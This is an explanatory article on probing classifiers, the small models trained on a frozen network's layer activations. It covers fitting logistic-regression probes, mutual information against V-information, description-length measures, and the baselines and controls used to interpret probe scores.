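# Probing classifiers: assessing a trained network by reading its frozen layers

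## What a probing classifier is and how one is trained

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal activity of a larger neural network. The larger network is already trained, and its parameters stay fixed while the probe learns. If the probe then predicts the property better than chance on new inputs, the internal activity carries information about that property. Researchers can use probes to test whether a translation system represents the grammar of a sentence while translating it, or whether a network that sorts photographs by object also represents where the object is in the picture. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rank probes among the most widely used tools for studying the insides of neural networks.

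### Layers, activations and frozen weights

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is also numerical, such as the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or a list of numbers for each word in a sentence. The calculation runs in stages, called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of them, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results are called the layer's activations. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. To train the network, an algorithm runs through many examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

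Training adjusts a network to improve its output, but nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute, so what their activations come to represent is a by-product. A layer's representation of an input is the full list of activations it produces for that input. The list may contain a few hundred numbers or a few million, and a person reading it has no labels to go by.

A frozen network is a trained network whose weights stay fixed while somebody studies it. It is usually a pretrained network, meaning one trained on broad data so that others can reuse it for their own tasks. The probe is trained on labels, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and freezing prevents those labels from influencing the network under study. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), which applies probes to large language models reading patient records, states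 that "supervision enters only through the probe". Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, suggest thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in the network, which measure the temperature without changing it.

### The notation, and what a score depends on

Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives a notation for each part of a probing experiment. In his example, a network classifies text as positive or negative, and a researcher then probes the network for parts of speech.

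| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| f | the frozen network, which maps an input x to an output y | the sentiment network |
| D_O | the original dataset, on which f learned its task | texts with sentiment labels |
| f_l(x) | the representation of x at layer l | activations for a text at, say, layer 6 |
| z | the probed property | part of speech |
| g | the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a guess at z | a small classifier |
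| D_P | the probing dataset, for training and scoring g | texts with part-of-speech labels |

Belinkov writes the probe's score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f is the network being probed, D_O is the network's training data, and D_P is the probe's dataset. A larger probe may score higher on the same representation because, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, accuracy reflects the probe's capacity as well as the information in the representation. A smaller or harder D_P also changes the score, and training the same architecture on a different D_O produces a different f. A result such as "the network encodes part of speech, 95%" is therefore a claim about two models and two datasets. Belinkov adds that the networks people want to compare have mostly learned from different data, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in score to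 the architecture.

A probe's score also depends on which layer it reads and how the researcher condenses that layer's output. A language network produces one list of numbers per word or word fragment, but a probe for a property of the whole text needs a single list, so the researcher has to average the lists, keep the last one, or combine them in some other way. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of networks trained on DNA sequences, tests up to six of these methods with two kinds of probe to measure how much the score changes while the network stays fixed.

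### From a question to a set of stored activations

*Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) tested whether a list of numbers representing a whole sentence records who did what to whom. The property they chose was whether the word "school" names the doer or the receiver of the action. Belinkov stresses that the researcher has to name the property in advance, so a probe cannot reveal properties that nobody thought to test for.

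The next step is to obtain labels. Ettinger and colleagues built simple sentences, some active and some passive, so that they knew the right label for each. Every sentence contained "school", so the word's presence alone could not reveal the label. Other labels are even easier to obtain. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, probed for sentence length, which a computer can count.

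The researcher then runs each input through the frozen network once, stores the activations, and can fit a probe for every layer without running the network again. Probes for image networks can be very large. Alain and Bengio report that the early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, produce a few million activations per picture, so a single probe could take up gigabytes, more than the entire network. For that network, they kept a fixed random subset of the activations. For another, ResNet-50, they pooled each channel (the responses of one filter across the whole picture) into a single number.

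Before fitting the probe, the researcher splits the examples into three sets. The researcher fits the probe on the training set, uses the validation set to make any choices about how to fit it, and leaves the test set untouched until the end. Adi and colleagues divided 200,000 Wikipedia sentences into 150,000 for training and 25,000 each for validation and testing. How the examples are split can matter as much as how many there are. In a companion task, Ettinger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise sentences that mention a human being. They kept every human noun in the test set out of the training set, so the probe could not succeed by memorising a list of nouns. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) predicted facts about countries from the numbers that represent their names, and they too tested only on countries absent from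 training.

### Fitting a logistic regression

The standard probe is a logistic regression. Write h for the stored representation f_l(x). For each class k the probe has one weight per activation, collected in a list w_k, and a constant b_k, the bias. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias, which gives the class a score s_k = w_k · h + b_k. The softmax function turns the scores of all K classes into probabilities:

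p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K))

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The probe is linear because its scores are weighted sums of the activations, with no hidden layer in between.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the probe predicts a yes-or-no property. With two classes, the score for "no" can be fixed at zero, so the probe needs only one set of weights, for "yes". If the input gives activations (1, 0.5), and the probe has weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5, the score for "yes" is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. Softmax converts this score into the probability that the property holds, which is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%.

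If the true label is "yes", the probe's loss on this example is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the label is "no", the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and it would be higher still if the probe had been more confident in "yes". Training adjusts the weights and bias to lower the loss. If the label is "yes", the probability is 0.27 too low, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.27 times each activation to its weight, and 0.27 to the bias. The weights become (2.27, −0.87), the bias becomes −0.23, and the probability for the same input rises to 0.83.

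Over a whole training set of N examples, the quantity to minimise is the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which probes language models for misconceptions before they write an answer, uses the usual form:

L(W, b) = −(1/N) Σ_i ln p(z_i | h_i) + (1/2C) ‖W‖²

Here p(z_i | h_i) is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label of example i, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is a form of regularisation, the general term for methods that limit how closely a model fits its training data. A small C means a heavy penalty.

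Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem. If the loss is plotted as height against the probe's weights and biases, a straight line between any two points on the surface never passes below it, so the surface is a single bowl. The loss surface of a large neural network is uneven, and two training runs can end in different places. With a linear probe, as Alain and Bengio point out, local minima are not an issue, and moving downhill leads to the best fit from any starting point. Differences between layers' scores are therefore not due to chance in the fitting. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of networks for brain-wave recordings, repeated fits of the probe on the same frozen features returned identical values.

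Representations are long and labelled examples are often few. When there are more activations than examples, a linear probe can usually find weights that classify the training set perfectly, whatever the labels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted probes without a penalty for 148 visual concepts, and all 148 classified their training examples without error. When a probe does this, the loss has no minimum, because doubling every weight makes the probe more confident and brings the loss closer to zero. Adding the penalty gives the loss a minimum. A perfect training score is still no evidence about the network, which can only come from testing the probe on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

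The strength of the penalty can be chosen using a validation set. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which probes networks pretrained on brain scans, fits the probe on the training set at nine penalty strengths, keeps the one with the lowest validation loss, and applies that probe directly to the test set. It first standardises the activations, shifting and scaling each one to have mean zero and the same spread, using means and spreads computed from the training set alone. Without standardisation, the penalty would fall hardest on activations with small numerical values, because those need large weights. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that standardising cannot change whether a linear probe could separate the classes.

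When z is a quantity, such as the amount of noise in an image, researchers replace logistic regression with a linear regression that has the same kind of penalty, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) does. Some also fit probes with a hidden layer. Linear probes remain the usual choice because, as Lee and Kondor observe in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they are unlikely to be mistaken for a large network that solves the task by itself.

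### Scoring the probe

Ettinger and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 sentences, tested them on 500, and compared three ways of turning a sentence into numbers. Two of them average the numbers for the individual words, and the third, Skip-Thought, is a network that reads the words in order. For all three, the probes identified whether "school" occurred in a sentence with 100% accuracy. On whether the school was the doer, accuracy was 48% and 49% for the averages, which is about chance, and 91% for Skip-Thought. "The school hired the professor" and "the professor hired the school" contain the same words and so have the same average, which means no probe could tell them apart from the average. Skip-Thought's result is harder to interpret because, as Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge, a crude rule about word order might be enough for sentences this simple.

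Adi and colleagues trained probes to predict which of eight length bands a sentence belonged to. Always guessing the most common band would have been right 20.1% of the time. Probes on a network that reads words in order reached 82 to 87%. Probes on plain averages of word vectors reached 45 to 65%, even though averaging would seem to discard the number of words. Averaging more words pulls the result closer to zero, so smaller values indicate a longer sentence. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the score. A representation can therefore contain a property that nobody intended to put there, and the score alone doesn't show how it got there.

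Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can make a probe look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other. In Gupta and colleagues' data on cities, always giving the most common answer was right 97% of the time, and the probe was right 99% of the time. Many studies therefore report AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing however rare the positive cases are. If three positive cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

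A test set from the same pool as the training set measures how well the probe does on similar data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe or network was trained on and the data it is later given. A probe that relies on an accidental pattern in its training data may fail under such a shift. The automated-driving study deliberately includes a shift in one of its tests by training its probes on scenes from two towns and testing them in a third.

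### Neighbouring methods

Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained network and labels as probing, but it also changes the network's own weights. The fine-tuned network may well score higher, but that score measures what the network can do after further training, while a probe measures the network as it is. The two methods can therefore give different results. Belinkov cites a 2020 experiment by Tamkin and colleagues, who scrambled the weights of chosen layers during fine-tuning and found a mismatch between the features that probes read well and the features that mattered for fine-tuning.

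Saliency maps are heat maps that colour each pixel of an input image by how sensitive the network's output is to it. For a photograph of a mug, the map may highlight the handle, but it does not show whether a middle layer represents the handle's shape, colour or position. To find that out, one would train a probe on each property, though a probe does not point to a location in the image. Barez and colleagues warn that different saliency methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

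Labelling single neurons means looking for neurons whose activations track something recognisable. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A probe reads all the activations together, so it can find a property that no single neuron tracks. Suppose two neurons give (3, 2) and (8, 7) when the property holds, and (2, 3) and (7, 8) when it does not. No cut-off on either neuron alone separates the two groups, but a weighted sum with weights of 1 and −1 equals 1 when the property holds and −1 when it does not.

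### Origins

The idea came from neuroscience. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes how several groups between 2003 and 2008 trained models to link brain scans to what people were seeing or reading. For artificial networks, Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies of word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that stand for single words. One, by Gupta and colleagues, dealt with countries and cities. In the other, *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn fitted linear classifiers to embeddings in seven languages and found that the embeddings captured part of speech especially well, and case, gender, number and tense to varying degrees. In 2016 the method spread to networks that process whole sentences. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight asked whether a translation network picks up grammar as a by-product.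 Ettinger and colleagues, who likened their method to decoding brain activity, and Adi and colleagues both released sentence studies that August. Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image classifiers the same year, fitting linear probes to successive layers to see how well each probe predicted the class of the pictured object.

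## Information that is present and information that is easy to read out

Alain and Bengio's probes were more accurate at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, which distinguishes a thousand kinds of object, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong, and a probe on the last block of layers got 31% wrong. Even so, later layers can't contain more information about the object than earlier ones, in the standard mathematical sense of "information".

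### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about a property z before anyone has looked at the input is its entropy:

H(z) = −Σ_k p(z = k) log₂ p(z = k)

The sum runs over the values that z can take. Suppose z is whether a photograph of the savannah shows a lion. If half of the photographs do, H(z) is 1 bit. If one in ten does, H(z) is only 0.47 bits, because "no lion" is then a fairly safe guess. H(z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation h. The mutual information between h and z is the reduction:

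I(h; z) = H(z) − H(z | h)

The mutual information between h and z is zero when they are independent, and it equals H(z) when h fully determines z. The definition assumes the best possible prediction of z from h, however much computation that takes. From here on, a property counts as present in a representation if some function, however complex, could recover it.

Each layer of a network computes its activations from those of the layer before, without a second look at the picture. The data processing inequality covers this situation. For any function t,

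I(t(h); z) ≤ I(h; z)

Anyone who has h can calculate t(h), so they can predict from h anything they could predict from t(h). The pixels therefore hold at least as much information about the lion as any layer does, and no layer holds more than the one before it. Yet the probes' errors fall with depth, which Alain and Bengio admit looks like a contradiction at first.

They illustrate the solution with a photograph of a lion, printed once as a picture and once as a hex dump, the digits and letters that encode the file. Both contain the same information, but a person can recognize the lion more easily from the picture.

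Encryption creates the widest possible gap between the information a file contains and what anyone can easily read out of it. Suppose the photograph is encrypted with a public key and the decryption key is kept secret. With unlimited computing power, one could encrypt every possible photograph with the public key until one matched, so the encrypted file has the same mutual information with "lion" as the original. In practice, nobody without the secret key could tell from the file whether the photograph showed a lion. Decrypting the file adds no information, but it makes the lion easy to recognize. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the same argument about encrypted text.

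### Networks that lose nothing

In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an image classifier in which the information stays exactly constant from layer to layer. They divided each layer's activations into two halves, a and b. Each block passes b on after a reversible reshuffle and replaces a with a + F(b), where F is a stack of ordinary layers. The block can be run backwards by undoing the reshuffle to get b, calculating F(b) again, and subtracting it from a + F(b) to recover a. F itself does not need to be reversible.

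One reversible network, with 29 million weights, misclassified 26.7% of the test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary ResNet of similar size misclassified 24.7%, and a larger reversible version with 181 million weights matched that figure. Running the smaller version backwards from its last layer before the output stage reproduced the input images with a relative error of about three parts in a million. Jacobsen and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to its layers, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose with depth to slightly over 77%, much as it did in the ordinary ResNet, so the class became easier to read out even though the information about it stayed the same. They first averaged the activations over all positions in the image, which discards information, but an average is a weighted sum, so the classifiers were still linear probes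 of the full, reversible layers, with fewer weights to fit.

Many language networks also lose no information about their input, although they weren't designed to preserve it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for networks that read text from left to right and use smooth functions in their layers. For any two different texts, the distance between the resulting activations is a function of the network's weights. Because this function is smooth in a strong sense, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that random starting weights have probability zero of falling in it. The first case is ruled out because one can construct weights that give the two texts different activations. Gradient descent does not then move the weights into the small set. When Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five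 billion pairs of texts in six networks, they found no two texts with the same activations.

They also recovered the text with an algorithm that uses the activations at every position in one layer. It tries candidate word fragments for the first position until one reproduces the observed activations, then moves on to the second. It reconstructed 100 texts of 20 word fragments each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem, attributes the whole difficulty to computing the answer efficiently.

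Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails on such a network, missing information cannot be the reason. Whether a property is present therefore has the same answer at every layer of these networks, and one can give that answer without looking inside. The proof does not cover every architecture. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers, a common type of image network, as an open problem, and many image classifiers use steps that can discard information, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

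### Two bits and their XOR

A property can be fully present in a representation and still be impossible for a linear probe to read. For example, suppose a representation consists of two activations, a and b, each set to 0 or 1 by its own fair coin toss. Let z be their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Since z is 1 half of the time, H(z) is 1 bit. Since a and b together determine z, H(z | a, b) is 0, and the representation carries one full bit about z. Either activation alone carries no information about z, because z is 1 half of the time whether that activation is 0 or 1.

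The probe is a logistic regression with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias c. If all three start at zero, the probe initially gives z = 1 a probability of 1/2 for every input.

| a | b | z | Error (1/2 − z) | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the sum, over the inputs, of the error times the activation. When the probe predicts 1/2 for every input, only the two rows with a = 1 count for w₁, and their errors cancel. The same happens for w₂, and for the bias all four errors cancel. Because the problem is convex, no step of any size lowers the loss. The best logistic regression therefore predicts 1/2 every time, with a loss of 1 bit per example, the same as a probe without access to a and b. Its accuracy can still be better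 than chance, since the linear rule "yes, unless both are 0" gets three of the four inputs right. But a probe that applies this rule with high confidence has such a large loss on the fourth input that its average loss is worse than that of guessing.

Next, we add a third unit that computes the product ab. An ordinary unit can do this by adding a and b, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. As the last column shows, z equals a + b − 2ab, which is a weighted sum of the three activations. A probe with the score 20(a + b − 2ab) − 10 gives the right answer a probability of 0.99995, and larger weights bring it as close to 1 as we like. The new unit adds no information, since it is calculated from a and b, but it does part of the computation of z.

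*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues that had a similar result in a real network, one trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but linear probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour is the XOR of whose stone it is and whose turn it is, so the low accuracy on colour showed little about whether the network keeps track of the board.

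### V-information

Xu and colleagues turned the idea of a limited observer into a definition. Let V be a set of predictors, for example all logistic regressions. Given a representation h, a predictor f assigns the probability f[h](z) to each value of z. The uncertainty that remains for an observer who may only use predictors from V is

H_V(z | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[h](z)]

E stands for the average over inputs, and "inf" for the lowest value that the predictors in V reach or approach. H_V(z) is the same quantity when the predictor sees no input. The V-information from h to z is

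I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

The quantity inside the "inf" is the average loss that training a probe reduces, so anyone who has trained a probe has already nearly estimated V-information. Suppose a property holds for half of the inputs, so H_V(z) is 1 bit, and a linear probe's average test loss is 0.45 bits. The estimated V-information for linear probes is then 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 bits.

Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore their input, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. This ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. With any smaller set, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and a calculation can increase V-information. Adding the product unit in the XOR example raises V-information from 0 to 1 bit when V is the set of logistic regressions. Decrypting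 the encrypted photograph raises it from about zero to nearly all the information about the lion when V is the set of functions that recognise objects in pictures.

Linear probes improve with depth because the V-information available to them about the class rises from one layer to the next, even though the layers' mutual information with the class stays level or falls. The falling errors of Alain and Bengio's probes reflect this rise in V-information and are not evidence about mutual information. A property is readable, and not merely present, when a probe of a stated kind predicts it better than suitable baselines do.

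V-information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers because one would have to rule out every pattern that some function might exploit. For a simple family such as linear predictors, Xu and colleagues prove that the error of a V-information estimate from N examples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

### How powerful should a probe be?

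The definition does not specify which family of probes to choose, and researchers studying language networks disagreed sharply about this in 2020. Most had favoured simple probes because a complicated one might learn the task by itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued for using the most powerful probe one can train.

Their argument starts from the premise that probing is an attempt to estimate mutual information. Let p(z | h) be the true probabilities and q(z | h) those that the probe assigns. The probe's average loss splits into two parts:

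H_q(z | h) = H(z | h) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits that the probe's wrong probabilities cost, and it is never negative. It follows that

I(h; z) ≥ H(z) − H_q(z | h)

Any probe gives a lower bound on the information a representation contains about a property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. In the XOR example, logistic regression gives a bound of 0 bits, which is valid but uninformative, while a probe with a hidden layer recovers the full bit. On this view, there is no distinction between a probe learning the task and the representation encoding the property.

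Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a pretrained language network, in eleven languages, training 50 probes of varying depth and size for each estimate and keeping the best. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, and 0.23 bits remained after reading BERT's representation. They made the same estimate for fastText, a set of word embeddings that ignore context. In six of the eleven languages, more uncertainty remained with BERT than with fastText; for Basque, the figures were 0.36 and 0.29 bits. In theory this is impossible, because BERT's representation of a word in a sentence also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the best of 50 probes had still failed to find information that was certainly there. With limited training data, the ease of extracting a property affects even an estimate that is meant to ignore it.

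Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences always produce different representations. They concluded that BERT's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would measure something about English or Basque and nothing about BERT. They took this as a reason to doubt that probing makes sense, and urged others to find a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

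In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics but reject the premise that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information. They point out that an encrypted document and its plain version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, yet the plain version is more useful because somebody has already decrypted it. A researcher who chooses a family V is stating a hypothesis about the form in which the network holds the property, which the probe then tests. This seems the better reading, especially since Nikolaou and colleagues proved a result that answers Pimentel and colleagues' question for a large class of language networks without any experiment.

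This distinction also explains the older worry that a powerful probe may do the computation itself. A probe with a hidden layer, trained on the raw XOR bits, will learn to compute their product and score 100%. The score correctly shows that the information is present, but it isn't evidence that the network has computed anything, because the probe is reading the network's unprocessed input. In the extreme case, an entire image classifier could be attached to the pixels as a "probe" and identify a thousand kinds of object from them.

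Judging representations only by how well very simple probes do can also mislead. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pareto Probing* that a one-hot encoding often ranks above BERT by this standard. This encoding is a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary and a 1 in the entry for the current word. It does well because a word's identity mostly determines its part of speech, and no other representation makes the identity so easy to read. *Pareto Probing* recommends training probes over a range of complexity, reporting the best accuracy at each level, and using harder tasks. When the probe had to work out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, BERT was far ahead of representations that ignore context.

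Linear probes can also miss a property that a network represents non-linearly. Lee and colleagues list several such cases, including networks that represent a word's position in concentric shells, where only the distance from the centre matters. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a gap between what linear and non-linear methods can recover, even when a network stores each property along its own direction.

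One could try to limit a probe's power by counting the bits its weights can hold. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues that if the weights can hold at most P bits, and there are N training examples with balanced yes-or-no labels, a probe that gets no help from the representation can beat guessing by an amount at most proportional to √(P/N). High accuracy on a large dataset then shows that the probe has not simply memorised the labels. It is weaker evidence that the probe has not computed the property itself, because some rules, such as XOR, which needs only one hidden unit, take very few bits to store.

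The choice between linear and more complex probes often matters less than the dispute suggests. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested whether language networks track which way an imagined observer is facing. Probes with a hidden layer were more accurate than linear ones, but the same network scored highest with both kinds, and its accuracy rose up to layer 20 and then fell. Belinkov mentions older studies with the same pattern, but warns that rankings can change under other measures, such as selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy with its ability to memorise random labels. Some researchers now train several kinds of probe side by side. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) uses a linear probe, a small neural network and a more flexible "boosted" model for each property.

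### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring both how well a probe predicts a property and how much effort that takes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations h₁ to hₙ, but only Alice has the labels z₁ to zₙ, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, she can send a label to which the probe assigns probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. But Bob does not have a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey one to him.

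The online code deals with this by letting Bob train the probe himself. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed. Alice sends a first small block of labels without any compression. Both now train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the second block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, she compresses the third block with the new probe, and so on to the end. If K is the number of classes, t_i the number of labels sent by the end of block i, S the number of blocks, and θ_i the weights of the probe trained on the first t_i examples, the total length is

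L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θ_i}(z_{t_i+1}, …, z_{t_{i+1}} | h_{t_i+1}, …, h_{t_{i+1}})

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, split into blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block takes 100 bits with either representation. With the first representation, the successive probes give each correct label a probability of 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.98. The remaining blocks take 15, 15 and 17 bits, for a total of about 147. With the second representation, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.98, and the blocks take 74, 64 and 17 bits, for a total of a little over 255. The last probe is equally good in both cases, so only the description length reflects that the second representation needed more examples to reach that level.

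Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language network with a layer of fixed word embeddings (layer 0) and two layers that use context. They probed for part of speech, with 45 tags and about 950,000 labelled words. The first block ended at 0.1% of the data, and each later block ended about twice as far through the data as the one before. The last probe was trained on the first half of the data and used to send the second half. For comparison, they used a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag.

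| Layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Length, part of speech (kilobits) | Length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Accuracy is misleading at layer 0, where the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, while a real part of speech sometimes depends on the rest of the sentence, which layer 0 does not contain. But the probe has to learn the random tags word by word, so their description length is almost twice that of the real tags. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison at layer 0 with ten sizes of probe. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Accuracy also failed to rank layers 1 and 2 reliably, because their order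 changed with the random seed.

They also computed description length with a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and training removes units that take more bits to send than they save. The totals were similar to those from the first method. At layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for part of speech, and to 214 and 137 for the random tags. Learning a regular relation between representation and label thus seems to take fewer examples and a smaller probe.

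Measuring description length still requires choosing a probe. *Pareto Probing* objects that the result depends on which weights the code can send in few bits, so one can tune the code to favour a particular kind of probe. The online code also depends on the agreed type of probe and training procedure. Voita and Titov's ten settings are reassuring, though all ten used networks with one or two hidden layers. The idea has spread beyond probing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. A rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss.

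### Which question each measure answers

The XOR example separates the three measures, if V is the set of logistic regressions and Alice and Bob also use one.

| Measure | Question | Raw bits a and b | With the unit ab added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Could anyone recover the property, with unlimited computation? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| V-information | How well can the best probe of this kind predict it? | 0 bits | 1 bit |
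| Description length | How much does it cost to learn to predict it and then to send the labels? | about 1 bit per label throughout | 1 bit per label in the first block, then almost nothing |

Hewitt and colleagues note that V-information does not account for how many examples the probe needs, and they regard description length as a complement to it. They advise choosing the family of probes for reasons from outside the experiment. Linear probes are a good choice for the class of an image because the last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the representation just before it into a form that a linear probe can read. At an earlier layer, a linear probe measures how close the representation is to that form. Nothing in the network's design requires other properties, such as the object's position in the picture, to take a linear form, so when a linear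 probe fails to read such a property, the layer may still hold it in another form.

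## Baselines and controls for a probe's score

Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. We can't tell from the score alone, because it can come from imbalanced labels, the input itself, the architecture, memorization by the probe, or something the network learned in training. Researchers use a different comparison to test for each.

### Is 87.8 a high score?

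Suppose a probe predicts whether the main verb of a sentence is in the past or present tense with 87.8% accuracy. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) tested probes on this task and nine others, using 100,000 sentences to train each probe and 10,000 to test it. No main verb in the training sentences was also a main verb in the test sentences. Each probe had a hidden layer and took as input the single list of numbers that a network produces to represent a sentence.

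| Source of the prediction | Accuracy on tense |
|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 50.0% |
| Sentence length | 56.5% |
| Word counts | 77.7% |
| Average of the word vectors | 89.1% |
| Untrained network | 89.2% |
| Same network, trained to translate | 89.5 to 90.5% |
| Estimated upper bound | 85.0% |

Always guessing the most common label gives the accuracy achievable from label frequencies alone. Here the two tenses are equally common, so this baseline is 50%, well below the probe's 87.8%. In Gupta and colleagues' data on cities, the baseline was 97%.

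The next three rows use the raw input or something simple computed from it. If they score as well as the probe, the property was already easy to read before the network processed the input. Word counts do surprisingly well on tense because English sentences tend to keep to one tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the other verbs are a good clue to it. A network whose probe scored 87.8% would have made tense no easier to read than it already was from the average of its input word vectors.

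One baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture as the one under study but random weights. Random weighted sums preserve much of the input and mix in information from neighbouring words, so a probe can often do well on them. Only what the trained network adds to this baseline can be credited to its training. Learning to translate raised the probe's score by at most about one percentage point for tense, and by about five for whether the subject is singular or plural (from 85.8% to between 90.3% and 90.9%). When the task was to spot sentences in which a word had been swapped for an odd one, a probe scored 54.2% on the average of the word vectors and 73.3% on the untrained network. Training the network to translate left the score at 73.3%, so the entire gain over the average came from the architecture.

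The baseline has to closely match the trained network's architecture. A different untrained network, built from convolutions, reached only 78.2% on tense. It also matters which parts of the baseline are untrained. Conneau and colleagues gave their random networks word vectors trained on a large body of text, so even this baseline depends partly on training.

An upper bound, or skyline, helps avoid the opposite mistake of blaming the network for a low score when the task or the labels are at fault. Belinkov lists three kinds: human performance, the best published result, and a model trained directly to predict the property from the input, without the frozen layers. The 85% in the table estimates label quality. An automatic parser supplied the labels, and one of the researchers checked those for 200 sentences by hand, so the margin of error is about five points either way. A probe can also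 exceed this bound by learning the parser's mistakes.

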